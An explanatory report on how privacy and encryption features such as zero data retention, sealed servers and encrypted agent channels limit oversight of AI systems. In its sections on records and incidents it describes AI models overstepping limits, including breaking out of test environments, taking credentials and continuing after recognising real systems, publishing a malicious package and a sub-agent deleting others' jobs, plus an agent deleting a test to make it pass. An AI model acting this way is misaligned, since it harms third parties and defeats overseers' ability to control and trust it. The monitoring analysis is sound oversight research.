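# Privacy and encryption features that blind the overseers of AI systems

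## What overseers need to see and what confidentiality removes

Overseeing an AI system means checking what people do with it and how the system itself behaves. Overseers do most of this by reading users' prompts, the system's answers, and the commands issued by AI agents (models that carry out tasks by operating other software). Several ordinary privacy and security features prevent some or all overseers from seeing this material. A company can delete prompts once it has answered them, run its model on hardware that its own staff cannot inspect, or let customers run the model on their own machines. Some companies withhold the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and agents can exchange messages over encrypted connections. Companies introduced these features mostly to protect customers or trade secrets, and the loss of oversight was a side effect.

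### Who is watching, and what they look at

An overseer is anyone charged with checking how people use an AI system or how it behaves. The closest overseer is the provider, the company that runs the model and sells access to it, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The deploying organisation is the hospital, bank or software firm that offers the model to its own staff or customers, and it can see much of how they use it. The blog Somantix Ledger compared two versions of OpenAI's policy for business workspaces. The older version let only end users view their conversations, while the newer one lets workspace administrators view, export and delete them.

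Outside evaluators, the research groups and auditors that test a model without working for its provider, generally see what the provider agrees to show them. Regulators enforce rules across an industry, so they rarely need one person's chat and more often want records, incident reports and figures they can compare. Police tend to get involved late, when they already have a suspect in mind, and want stored text they can tie to a name.

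Overseers can examine five kinds of material. The first is prompts and outputs. The second is the chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes before its answer. The third is tool calls, the structured instructions a model uses to make another program act, for instance to run code or send an email. The fourth is account and payment data, which covers names, addresses, cards and devices. Some of this data comes from outside sources. Under OpenAI's *EU privacy policy*, for example, the company also receives information from security and safety partners to prevent fraud and abuse. The fifth is aggregate patterns, which appear only when someone analyses many requests, sessions or accounts together. Finding misuse this way is called cross-session detection. A provider can lose access to one kind of material and keep another, so it may still know whose card paid for a prompt that it can't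 read.

### One request, from keyboard to deletion

When a user types a question about a lump in the neck into a chatbot's website, the words are unencrypted in the browser. The user, anyone who controls the computer, and other software running on the same page can read them. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) visited 42 chatbot sites in May 2026 and recorded everything the browser sent out. Twenty-one sites passed conversation titles to third-party trackers, and nine passed on prompts word for word. A chatbot site generates a short summary of what the user asked and uses it as the page title. Advertising and analytics scripts collect page titles all over the web, so they collected these too. On eight of the 25 general-purpose sites, a single company received both the conversation and the user's email address. ChatGPT and Grok leaked titles, but their operators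 had removed the trackers by the time the researchers returned for a closer look.

When the user presses enter, the browser encrypts the text before sending it. The internet carrier can see which site the user contacted, when, and roughly how much data passed. The encryption ends at the first server that holds the key, which may not belong to the company that runs the model. Many apps are "wrappers" that decrypt the prompt, re-encrypt it, and send it to a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Routers such as OpenRouter, which forward requests to one of many model hosts, do the same.

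The prompt becomes plaintext again in the memory of the provider's server, where the safety classifier usually runs. The classifier is an automated filter, often a smaller model, that scores text for categories such as weapons or child abuse. A provider can apply it to the prompt before the main model starts and to the answer before the user receives it. In between, the main model produces its chain of thought, any tool calls and the reply. Like the main model, the classifier needs readable text, so anything that hides the prompt from the server also disables any classifier outside the protected area.

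After sending its reply, the provider normally stores the conversation. OpenAI says authorised staff and contractors may open a consumer's chats for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support or fix a fault, to handle legal matters, and to improve the models unless the user has opted out. The company logs each access.

When a user deletes a ChatGPT chat, it disappears from view immediately. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* states that the company then deletes it permanently within 30 days, unless it has already separated the chat from the account or must keep it for security or legal reasons. OpenAI may also keep "temporary" chats for 30 days for safety purposes. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* sets the same 30-day limit, but if automated systems flag a conversation as breaking the usage policy, Anthropic may keep the text for two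 years and the classifier's scores for seven. Business customers get other terms. The owner of a ChatGPT Enterprise workspace can set a retention period of 90 days or more. Some organisations negotiate zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider keeps no prompts or responses after processing, with stated exceptions. Anthropic requires customers with this term to switch retention on for certain designated models.

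### Why the server has to read the prompt

The journey above involves two of the three basic kinds of encryption. Encryption in transit protects data as it moves from one machine to the next, and the receiving machine decrypts it. Encryption at rest protects data on a disk. It stops a thief who steals the disk from reading the data, but it does little against an employee or intruder who gets in through the provider's software, because the provider usually holds the key.

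End-to-end encryption is stricter. Only the communicating endpoints can decrypt a message, so the service carrying it cannot read it. Signal, iMessage and WhatsApp brought this encryption to ordinary users in the years after 2011. In *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* (January 2025), the cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out that these projects were relatively simple in one respect, since no server needed to process the data. A language model does have to process it, converting the prompt into numbers and multiplying them by billions of stored parameters, and the result depends on the words in the prompt. A good cipher makes those words look like random noise, and the same arithmetic on noise gives more noise. Designers therefore face what Green called a binary choice between sending plaintext to a server and using only what the phone can compute.

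Fully homomorphic encryption gets around this by letting a server calculate on encrypted data and return an encrypted result that only the user can open. At the time, Green thought it worked only for very small models, which a weak phone could run anyway, and that this limit would last.

In a conversation with a hosted chatbot, the provider's server is one of the ends. Calling the chat end-to-end encrypted means little unless the provider can't read the messages at that end either. Trusted execution environments, which are hardware-isolated areas of a processor, are meant to prevent the machine's operator from reading their contents. According to Green's essay, end-to-end encryption between people protects messages only during delivery, so one member of a group chat who turns on an AI feature can send everyone's messages to a server in plaintext.

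### Misuse and misalignment leave different traces

The term "safety monitoring" often covers both misuse, where a person uses an AI system to do harm, and misalignment, where an AI system pursues something its developer or user did not intend. Overseers have to look in different places for evidence of each.

To detect misuse by a user, an overseer needs the prompts, the outputs and some idea of who the user is. A single prompt is sometimes enough, but more often the overseer needs context. A request to debug a network scanner could come from a security engineer or an attacker, and the difference only appears when someone compares it with thirty other requests from the same payment card, or from six accounts that share a device. Misuse detection therefore relies heavily on stored history and account data, which privacy-minded customers would prefer the provider not to have.

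Misalignment can occur even when the user has done nothing wrong and the prompt is ordinary. For example, an engineer asks an agent to make a failing test pass, and the agent deletes the test. The overseer needs the tool calls to see what the agent did, and the chain of thought because it may indicate why, but hardly needs the engineer's name. Aggregate figures also help if they are sorted by model version and type of task rather than by person. Evaluators can collect some of this evidence from their own test prompts, without real users, which makes misalignment the easier of the two to reconcile with privacy. However, a model may behave differently in tests than in real work, and only records of real work would reveal that.

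Some of the hardest cases involve neither misuse nor malfunction. When a teenager tells a chatbot about wanting to die, the teenager isn't misusing it, and the model may be working as intended. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), announced that if a user under 18 has suicidal thoughts, the company will try to contact the user's parents and, if it can't reach them and harm is imminent, the authorities. This requires both readable content and a known identity, which is the most intrusive combination.

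### The case for confidentiality

People tell chatbots a great deal. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February 2026, found that about half use chatbots. Of those users, 42% ask for medical advice and 20% for emotional support or advice. A third of users in Spread Privacy's *Survey* said they tell chatbots things they keep from other people, though this was an online poll by DuckDuckGo, which has its own private chatbot to promote.

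Companies then lose this material. In early 2026 an independent researcher found that Chat & Ask AI, a wrapper app that claims more than 50 million users, had left its database open. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) put the researcher's haul at 300 million messages from over 25 million people. Among them, according to 404 Media

*Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* describes leaked messages that included requests for help with suicide notes, making methamphetamine and hacking apps. An overseer would want to see those messages, and the people who wrote them had the most to lose from the leak. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October the service exposed 17.6 million files, including private chats and business documents.

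Between July and November 2026, a team under HD Moore at the security firm Dragos sent about two million prompts to popular AI services. Each contained bait (cloud keys, hostnames, web addresses, passwords) that existed nowhere else, so anyone who tried to use it must have obtained the prompt. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reported three provider breaches, prompt theft and ignored zero-data-retention settings. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, none of the three providers knew of the intruders until Dragos contacted them, though the earliest break-in dated from mid-July. OpenRouter dropped three providers and removed 125 endpoints from its zero-retention list. If anything, the method undercounts thefts, since it misses any thief who reads a prompt but doesn't use the bait.

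Authorised readers are also a worry. OpenAI asks users not to enter sensitive information they would not want reviewed. Stanford's *Study exposes privacy risks of AI chatbot conversations* (2025) reported that six leading US companies feed user inputs back into their models, and that their privacy documents are often unclear. Courts can demand any data a company stores. Access built for legitimate watchers also attracts intruders. Green gives the example of Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that got into US telephone networks through their wiretapping systems.

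Altman argues that society should protect conversations with AI as it protects what people tell a doctor or a lawyer, with exceptions for automated monitoring and for human review of the gravest risks. A doctor hears everything the patient says, and privilege restricts whom the doctor may tell. The analogy therefore supports limits on disclosure, but does not by itself justify preventing the provider from reading the conversation at all. The breaches give a reason to do that, because a duty of confidentiality does not stop someone from stealing the data.

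Privacy concerns also deter people from asking chatbots some questions. Among Americans who do not use chatbots, 54% told Pew that concern about their personal information was a major reason, second to lack of interest at 60%. Gumusel, Yan and Otenen found reluctance to share sensitive information among 267 US users. For some people this caution is prudent; EFF's *Privacy Considerations with AI Tools* gives the example of someone collating research on human rights abuses. It is unclear how much people hold back overall, since surveys record stated reasons and nobody can count unasked questions. There is also evidence that many users are not cautious enough. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants reported telling a chatbot more when it seemed empathic, and most took no precautions. Those who did often found that the precautions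 limited what they could use the chatbot for.

All this makes a strong case for keeping prompts away from strangers, but the case for particular features is more mixed. Sealing the provider's servers would not stop trackers on the web page or browser add-ons from reading the text before it is encrypted. SC Media reported that some add-ons copy whole chatbot conversations for sale. Deleting logs limits what a later intruder can steal, but an intruder already inside can still copy prompts as they arrive.

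### What each feature hides

The table takes each feature in its plain form. Real products mix them and add exceptions.

| Feature | Who loses sight of what | Who still sees it |
|---|---|---|
| No retention | The provider loses past prompts and outputs, and with them most cross-session detection. Police and regulators find no content to request from it. | The provider's classifiers, while the request is running; the deploying organisation, if it keeps its own logs |
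| Sealed servers | The provider and the data-centre operator lose prompts and outputs even during processing. | The user; any classifier inside the sealed area. The provider keeps account and payment data. |
| On-device models | The provider loses prompts, outputs and tool calls, and often any sign that the model is running. | The device's owner; an employer that manages the device; police who seize and unlock it |
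| Hidden reasoning | Customers, deploying organisations and outside evaluators lose the full chain of thought. | The provider, as long as the model reasons in readable text. Customers still see outputs and usually tool calls. |
| Encrypted agent channels | Network operators, message carriers and company security teams lose what agents tell each other. | Whoever operates the agents at either end; the providers of hosted models behind them |

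The features can also be combined. If someone runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) on a home computer and lets it talk to other agents over an encrypted channel, only that person and whoever operates the other end remain in the right-hand column. If that person is the one misusing the model, there may be no overseer left. By contrast, when a hospital buys zero retention and logs its own staff's prompts, the ability to review those prompts moves from the provider to the hospital, and oversight then depends on whether anyone there reads the logs.

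## Deleting prompts after use

Providers that log business customers' prompts usually keep them for about a month. OpenAI keeps an abuse monitoring log when another company's software calls its models through the API (the interface for developers). An entry can contain the prompt, the response and data derived from them, such as a classifier's output. OpenAI keeps it for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or someone needs protecting from harm. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the same limit for its own API. These logs let automated systems, and occasionally staff, review an account's past activity. They are not meant for training, and since March 2023 OpenAI has trained on API data only if the customer opts in.

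Zero data retention (ZDR) keeps the text out of the provider's log. Classifiers still check each request as it arrives, but the provider can't compare it with the same customer's earlier or later requests. Customers need approval to use ZDR. OpenAI holds approved customers responsible for their own users' conduct, and Anthropic enables ZDR separately for each organisation.

### What zero retention leaves behind

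Zero retention has exceptions, which differ between the two companies. Anthropic lists most of its exceptions in *API and data retention*, and adds on a separate help page that it keeps the results of its safety classifiers.

| Material under ZDR | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and responses that no classifier flags | Discards them after processing | Discards them after sending the response |
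| Classifier results | Promises only to keep "customer content" out of its logs, which leaves room for keeping results | Keeps them |
| Text that a classifier flags | Discards it, unless it has withdrawn ZDR from that customer for a particular model | May keep it for up to two years |
| Suspected child abuse images | Keeps them for manual review | Keeps whatever the law requires |
| Data in features that need storage, such as uploaded files and batch jobs | Keeps it, sometimes until the customer deletes it | Keeps it, sometimes until the customer deletes it |

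A developer whose company has a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement with Anthropic can still cause prompts to be stored by accident. Anthropic's API does not block features that store data, so if a programmer at a bank with such an agreement submits prompts as an overnight batch, Anthropic stores them for 29 days.

OpenAI can withdraw ZDR from a particular customer, for particular models, if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent what it calls severe risk activity. It must first tell the customer in writing, and can then keep flagged text and have people read it. Advance notice works well enough when the suspect is one employee of a large firm, but if the suspect is the customer, it warns them before OpenAI can start keeping their text.

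Anthropic's exception for flagged text matters most for oversight, because it means Anthropic deletes only the text that looked harmless at the time. Zero data retention (ZDR) therefore does little harm to oversight when classifiers can recognise misuse from a single request, but a lot when the overseer needs to compare several requests.

### Why one request is rarely enough

Some material is incriminating by itself, so software can check for it before anything is deleted. To find a known child abuse image, software computes a short fingerprint of the file and looks it up in a list, which requires no stored history. Anthropic made 12,614 reports from such matches in the first half of 2026, and 2,018 more from a classifier that recognises new images.

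Hacking is different because attackers and defenders ask many of the same questions. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* includes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Neither question is alarming on its own. A classifier under ZDR may see several questions from the same conversation, since chat software usually resends the whole conversation with each new message, but it can't see the earlier questions once the user opens a new chat.

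A little arithmetic shows how much evidence gets lost. Suppose that one user in about 100,000 is misusing the model, so the odds of misuse are 1 to 100,000. Suppose also that a certain kind of request is 1.5 times likelier to come from a misuser than from anyone else. By Bayes' rule, each such request multiplies the odds by 1.5:

odds after n requests = 1.5ⁿ / 100,000

After one request, the odds of misuse are about 1 to 67,000, too low for any sensible provider to act on. They rise to 1 to 1,734 after ten requests and 1 to 30 after twenty. They pass even when the number of requests exceeds ln 100,000 / ln 1.5 = 28.4, so the 29th request brings them to about 1.28 to 1, a 56% probability of misuse. A single request could bring the odds to even only if it were 100,000 times more likely under misuse, and few requests are.

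False alarms are also easy to bound. If the model is right, at most one innocent user in 100,000 will ever reach a multiplier of 100,000, however long the monitor runs. Among a million innocent users, that means at most ten false accusations, compared with roughly ten real misusers, so an overseer would want a person to review the flagged accounts before closing any.

All this assumes that the requests are independent once the user's intentions are fixed, so that one such request from an innocent user doesn't make the next more likely. Real users constantly break this assumption. A security engineer who asks one question about network scanners will ask thirty, all because of the job. If 29 requests contain only five independent pieces of evidence, the correct multiplier is 1.5⁵, or 7.6, and the odds that the engineer is an attacker are still 1 to 13,000. A monitor that multiplies by 1.5 each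 time will report that the engineer is more likely than not an attacker.

Dependence between requests can also make the product understate the evidence. Houze's two questions might each have a ratio close to 1, so their product is too, even though the pair together is much more suspicious than either question alone. The running total above needs only one number per request, and Anthropic keeps classifier results even under ZDR, so in principle it could add up scores without keeping any text. But a score records only what the classifier measured when the request arrived. To find requests that are suspicious only in combination, or to apply a new classifier to old requests, the overseer needs the text or something close to it.

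Keeping text for a month has limits too. An attacker who sends one such request a week leaves four or five in the window. Four multiply the odds by five, and five multiply them by eight. If an attacker spreads 29 requests evenly over six accounts, each account has about five, and the odds for each stay near 1 to 13,000 unless the provider can tell that the six are linked.

The providers have argued mostly from examples that keeping a history of prompts improves detection. Neither Anthropic's explanations of its retention rule nor OpenAI's August announcement gives detection rates with and without that history, or a count of innocent customers flagged. The arithmetic makes a gain very plausible, but its size depends on how independent real requests are, which both companies have the data to estimate.

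### What the providers' records have caught

Anthropic makes its most direct claim in its August 2026 risk report. According to a security blogger's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company has seen attackers use a compromised account or API key against the customer's own systems, data, staff or clients. It caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. The summary gives no exact number, but the mechanism is convincing. Each request arrives with valid credentials from a respectable firm and looks unusual only when compared with that firm's normal behaviour. Under ZDR, the customer's privacy terms also apply to requests made by an attacker with the stolen key.

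Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes two cases. In one, criminals whom Anthropic links to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole AI keys during break-ins at several companies and used one key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. In the other, an espionage group that Anthropic connects to Russia had agents research and register web domains, set up servers, send phishing emails and rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. Registering a domain looks like routine office work unless someone can see it alongside the other steps.

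The threat report supports the general case for retention better than it supports special treatment for the newest models. Apart from one case of distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another on its outputs), every misuse case involved the older Haiku, Sonnet and Opus families. Anthropic credits the safeguards on Fable and Mythos, its most capable models, for the lack of malicious hacking on those models. Retention may have contributed, but so may the short time the models had been available. A stolen key also kept working for three weeks, which shows that storing text does not guarantee that misuse is caught quickly.

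Records can also reveal misbehaviour by the model. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 stored runs of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The test prompts said that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Opus 4.7 took credentials from one company, reached a database with several hundred rows of real data, and continued after recognising that the system was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real computers ran before the package registry removed it about an hour later. An unreleased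 research model scanned some 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic began the search on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing, so without the stored transcripts, probably nobody would have known about the incidents.

These were Anthropic's own tests, though, so no customer's privacy was at stake, and a reader could spot each break-in from a single run. The incidents are therefore evidence for keeping records, but not particularly for linking sessions. The earliest dated from April, and nobody read the evidence for about three months, until an embarrassing incident at a competitor prompted someone to look. Anthropic concluded that monitoring the logs in real time would have revealed the problem sooner.

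Two incidents in the August risk report also show the value of being able to review past use. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 contractors who rate Claude's answers worked without the filters that block dangerous biology, across some 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have flagged. Because Anthropic had kept transcripts, it could run a new classifier over them afterwards. The classifier flagged 62 transcripts outside deliberate safety testing, and Anthropic found no worrying misuse in them, ai.rud.is reports. Anthropic also raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

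In the other incident, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and one of its sub-agents deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it can't check because it did not log the employee's AI use and has no transcript.

A company can store text and examine very little of it. Anthropic's monitors sampled 0.2% of requests on some of its internal traffic. At that rate, the chance of examining at least one of 29 related requests is about 6%. The blogger notes that the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all happened on traffic sampled this lightly.

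### The 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of approved partners. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable has more safeguards, chiefly against hacking and biological misuse. With these releases, Anthropic began requiring that every prompt and response be kept for 30 days, including those sent through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. This changed nothing for consumers, whose chats Anthropic already stored, but it did affect business customers with zero data retention (ZDR). Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) warned clients that the rule overrode zero-retention agreements they had already negotiated, with no opt-out. Customers could still keep their old terms by staying on older models, or turn on retention in only one workspace.

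Anthropic gave its reasons for the rule in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* ("covered" is its word for models under the rule). Some attacks show up only across many requests, including state espionage, data extortion campaigns, and best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. Forrester mentions reducing false alarms as another aim, which makes sense because context can clear a security engineer of suspicion as well as expose an attacker.

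Under the rule, no Anthropic employee could read the stored text by default. If an automated system flagged something, a small set of approved reviewers could open it, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did. Anthropic deleted the rest after 30 days unless the law required otherwise. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's platform, the stored data stayed in the cloud provider's environment.

Forrester also noticed that the 30-day window matched a White House executive order on sharing new models with the government, and suggested that safety monitoring and government visibility were now "adjacent concepts". The connection seems weak, because the order set up a voluntary scheme for sharing unreleased models, not customers' prompts, and 30 days was already the usual retention period at Anthropic and OpenAI.

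The first prominent objection came within a day, from Microsoft. Babu, citing The Verge, reported for Reuters on 10 June that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the retention terms. Microsoft worried about customer data and confidential information. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to temporarily ban its employees* attributes the concern to Anthropic's ability to keep flagged material for up to two years and open it during an investigation, which might expose Microsoft's secrets to a rival. A shorter retention period would not have removed that risk. Meanwhile GitHub (2026), which Microsoft owns, was offering Fable 5 to users of its Copilot coding assistant. For business customers, it left the model off by default and warned administrators about retention.

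Banks, hospitals and law firms also objected. Many could not adopt the models because of the rule, according to Willing (2026) in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*.

In its August risk report, which Axios quotes, Anthropic called retention essential for catching attacks that span many requests, but expected the decision to be unpopular and to "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". On 19 August, five days after the report came out, OpenAI promised to keep offering zero data retention (ZDR) for its most advanced models. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) concedes Anthropic's main point, that OpenAI's existing ZDR checks judge each interaction alone and that some serious risks appear only across several. OpenAI's answer was Private Safety Processing, an automated system meant to look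 for patterns without letting the company's staff read the text.

Anthropic retreated at the start of September, when it launched Fable 5.1. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a comparable system that keeps the stored data in the customer's own cloud account. Until that system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention. Anthropic still argued that analysing each interaction and then discarding it is not sufficient, again citing stolen corporate credentials.

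The retreat was narrower than some headlines suggested. Anthropic's *Covered Models* still set 30 days as the default minimum retention period at the start of December 2026, and Anthropic had added Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to the list on 9 November. The temporary ZDR option covers the Fable models but not Mythos. It applies only to an eligible customer's internal business applications, though some products built on Claude may extend it to their business customers. Real-time classifiers keep running, and Anthropic can withdraw the option, including in response to misuse. The replacement was still being phased in.

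### Competition over monitoring

A provider that insists on retention bears most of the cost in lost sales, while much of the benefit goes to strangers who would otherwise have been hacked. A rival that monitors less can therefore win customers without paying for the harm. OpenAI's August announcement reads partly as a sales pitch of this kind. In it, OpenAI observed that "some recent frontier-model deployments" required retention, and that this conflicted with many organisations' obligations.

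The timing fits the theory, since Anthropic held out for less than three months and gave way about two weeks after OpenAI's offer. But OpenAI can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic had designed its replacement with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally important. That takes longer than two weeks, so customers were already pushing for a change before OpenAI made its offer.

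Under competition, both companies ended up promising to analyse behaviour across sessions without reading customers' text themselves, so the effect was not simply less monitoring. Anthropic might not have built such a system so soon if its customers had accepted the June rule. In June it held that it needed a month of stored text to catch the worst attacks. The drawback so far is that since September it has exempted some customers from this storage while the replacement is still rolling out.

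That concession can be defended because eligible customers are organisations that Anthropic or a cloud provider has vetted, so the starting odds of misuse are lower. If those odds are 1 to 10 million rather than 1 to 100,000, it takes 40 of the requests in the earlier example to reach even odds, and a provider might reasonably worry less. But the exemption is weakest against stolen keys, Anthropic's own leading example of the danger, because vetting a bank does not screen whoever steals its key.

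The strongest objection to the June rule was that regulated firms could not lawfully accept it, so requiring retention would only have shut them out. Willing makes the broad claim that storing proprietary data with the provider violates privacy frameworks and the EU's data protection law. That is too strong as a claim about whole industries. Anthropic tells American health customers that they can process patient data under a signed agreement with encryption, access controls and audit logs, and that they do not also need ZDR. OpenAI likewise allows patient data on certain services even where it retains the text. Anthropic reports more cautiously that many customers "found it difficult" to use models with retention, because strict rules govern who may see privileged legal papers, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and because adding a company that stores data means notifying clients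 and rewriting contracts.

The legal objection is probably decisive for some material, and for much of the rest it is an objection to cost and delay. Few of these firms seem to mind that a record exists. Large companies have long monitored their own staff for insider threats, and those Anthropic consulted wanted help extending this monitoring to AI agents. But they objected to Anthropic holding the record and its staff reading it. Moving the logs to the customer resolves that objection but splits the evidence. An attacker using keys stolen from six firms leaves a few unremarkable requests in each firm's logs, and no firm can see the others' logs.

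## Sealed servers that the provider cannot read

Zero data retention covers what happens after a request. While the model is processing a prompt, the provider's staff or an intruder can still copy it, and customers have to trust the provider's assurance that nobody did. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how such an assurance can fail by accident. A server update might add logging that nobody outside the company could detect, or a load balancer, which spreads traffic across servers, might record thousands of requests while engineers troubleshoot it.

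Confidential inference lets customers check a provider's privacy protections instead of relying on its promise. The provider runs the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), and the user's device verifies this before sending anything.

### How a device checks a machine it cannot see

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is usually a small area of a processor or a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others). The hardware encrypts the TEE's memory and blocks all other software from accessing it, including the operating system it runs on. The hardware also disables debugging tools that would let an operator pause the program and inspect it. Large language models run on GPUs as well as ordinary processors, so the protection has to cover both.

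Isolation proves nothing to a phone hundreds of miles away, which is why these systems also need remote attestation. As the server starts, a security processor built into the chip computes a hash of the first software to load. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single bit of the software. Each layer of software then checks the fingerprint of the next, up to the program that handles prompts. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes the rest of the exchange, which WhatsApp uses for features such as summarising unread messages:

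1. The phone sends the server a new random number.
2. The server creates a pair of keys inside the TEE. The private key stays there, and the public key goes to the phone.
3. The chip signs a report that covers the software fingerprints, a hash of the public key and the phone's random number. It signs with a key derived from a secret that is unique to that chip.
4. The phone checks the signature against a root key from the chip maker AMD, which the WhatsApp app already contains. It also checks that the fingerprints appear in a log kept by an outside company, Cloudflare.
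5. If everything matches, the phone encrypts the prompt so that only that TEE can read it. If any check fails, it sends nothing.
6. The TEE decrypts the prompt, runs the model, sends back an encrypted answer and discards its working data.

The random number stops an attacker from replaying an old report. Meta's system originally lacked this check, so anyone who had extracted a key from one machine could have impersonated it indefinitely, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay about a review of the system by the security firm Trail of Bits. Meta has since fixed this. The hash of the public key stops a dishonest server from showing the phone a genuine report from a sealed machine together with the server's own key.

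Attestation lets the phone check which software the server is running, but not whether that software is harmless. Someone still has to read the code, so the public log is as important as the chip.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac to handle alone. It set itself five requirements: stateless computation, guarantees enforced by technology, no privileged access for staff, "non-targetability", and software that outsiders can verify.

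Statelessness means that a server deletes the user's data once it has returned the answer. As a precaution against mistakes, the server also picks new random keys for its disk at every restart and never saves them, so anything left on the disk becomes unreadable. To keep staff out, Apple omitted general-purpose logging and the remote shell that administrators normally use to run commands. Only log entries and measurements that Apple specified and audited in advance can leave the server, so an engineer dealing with an outage can't open a live request to see what went wrong.

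Non-targetability means that an attacker who has compromised one server can't steer a chosen person's requests to it. A relay run by another company removes the device's internet address before the request reaches Apple. The device then has to prove that it may use the service without showing who it is, and for this Apple uses RSA blind signatures. In simplified form, Apple has a public key (N, e) and a private exponent d. The device picks a token m and a random number r, and sends Apple

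m · rᵉ mod N

Apple signs this by raising it to the power d, which gives mᵈ · r. The device divides by r and keeps mᵈ, a valid signature on m. When the device later presents m and mᵈ with a request, Apple can confirm that it issued the signature. But Apple has never seen m before, so it can't tell which device received the signature.

The load balancer, which doesn't receive the user's identity, offers the device a small set of servers, and the device encrypts the request only to those. A single compromised server can therefore read only a small, random share of the traffic.

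Apple records the fingerprint of every production release in a public log that it can add to but not secretly edit. Its devices won't send data to a server running anything else. If someone ordered Apple to start recording prompts, it would have to put the new software in the log, where researchers could find it. This deters secret changes, but researchers might not detect one immediately because Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software behind each fingerprint.

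In June 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres (Apple, *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*). Until then it had run only on Apple's chips in Apple's buildings, and InfoQ (2026) reports that those servers will stay in use. The Google machines use Intel processors, Google's Titan security chip and, according to Patil and Lagar-Cavilla's *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (2026), Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs.

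Where its system runs on Google machines, Apple no longer controls the building or makes the chips, so it added safeguards. It keeps a tamper-evident ledger of every one of these machines. For components that could leak user data, the attestation must rely on at least two independent vendors, so one vendor's stolen signing key isn't enough to fake it. Apple still decides which software its devices will trust. The protections were due to arrive gradually during a summer preview, so the earliest requests had fewer protections.

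Apple uses the Google machines for its most demanding work, including complex reasoning and agents. An agent offers a good deal more scope for misuse than a tool that summarises someone's messages. The extension therefore moves some of the activity that overseers care about most onto servers where neither Apple nor Google can watch it.

### How the other designs differ

Google announced its own system in *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025). The system runs Gemini models for features on devices such as Pixel phones. Google's AI chips (TPUs) had no conventional TEE at the time, so Google hardened them to give what it considers comparable protection.

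| | Apple | WhatsApp | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main hardware | Apple chips; Intel, Nvidia and Google chips in Google's data centres | AMD processors and Nvidia GPUs | AMD processors and hardened TPUs |
| Record of the software | Public log, with the software itself published later | Cloudflare's log; Meta gives programs to eligible researchers but keeps models and system prompts private | Public ledger of fingerprints, with a fuller record since September 2026 |
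| Past conversations | Deletes each request after answering | The phone sends the conversation again with each message | Discards them at the end of a session; plans an encrypted memory |
| What the company still receives | Preset logs and measurements | Preset logs and counters, plus web searches | Anonymous statistics |

Web searches are a gap in this protection. If someone asks WhatsApp's AI for a football score, the model writes a search query inside the TEE and sends it in plaintext to Meta, which passes it to a search company. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each prompt to five queries, doesn't attach the user's identity, and lets users turn the feature off. It protects its own safety checks more strictly, hiding even the size of the traffic between the main service and any model that classifies inputs, because the size might reveal the result.

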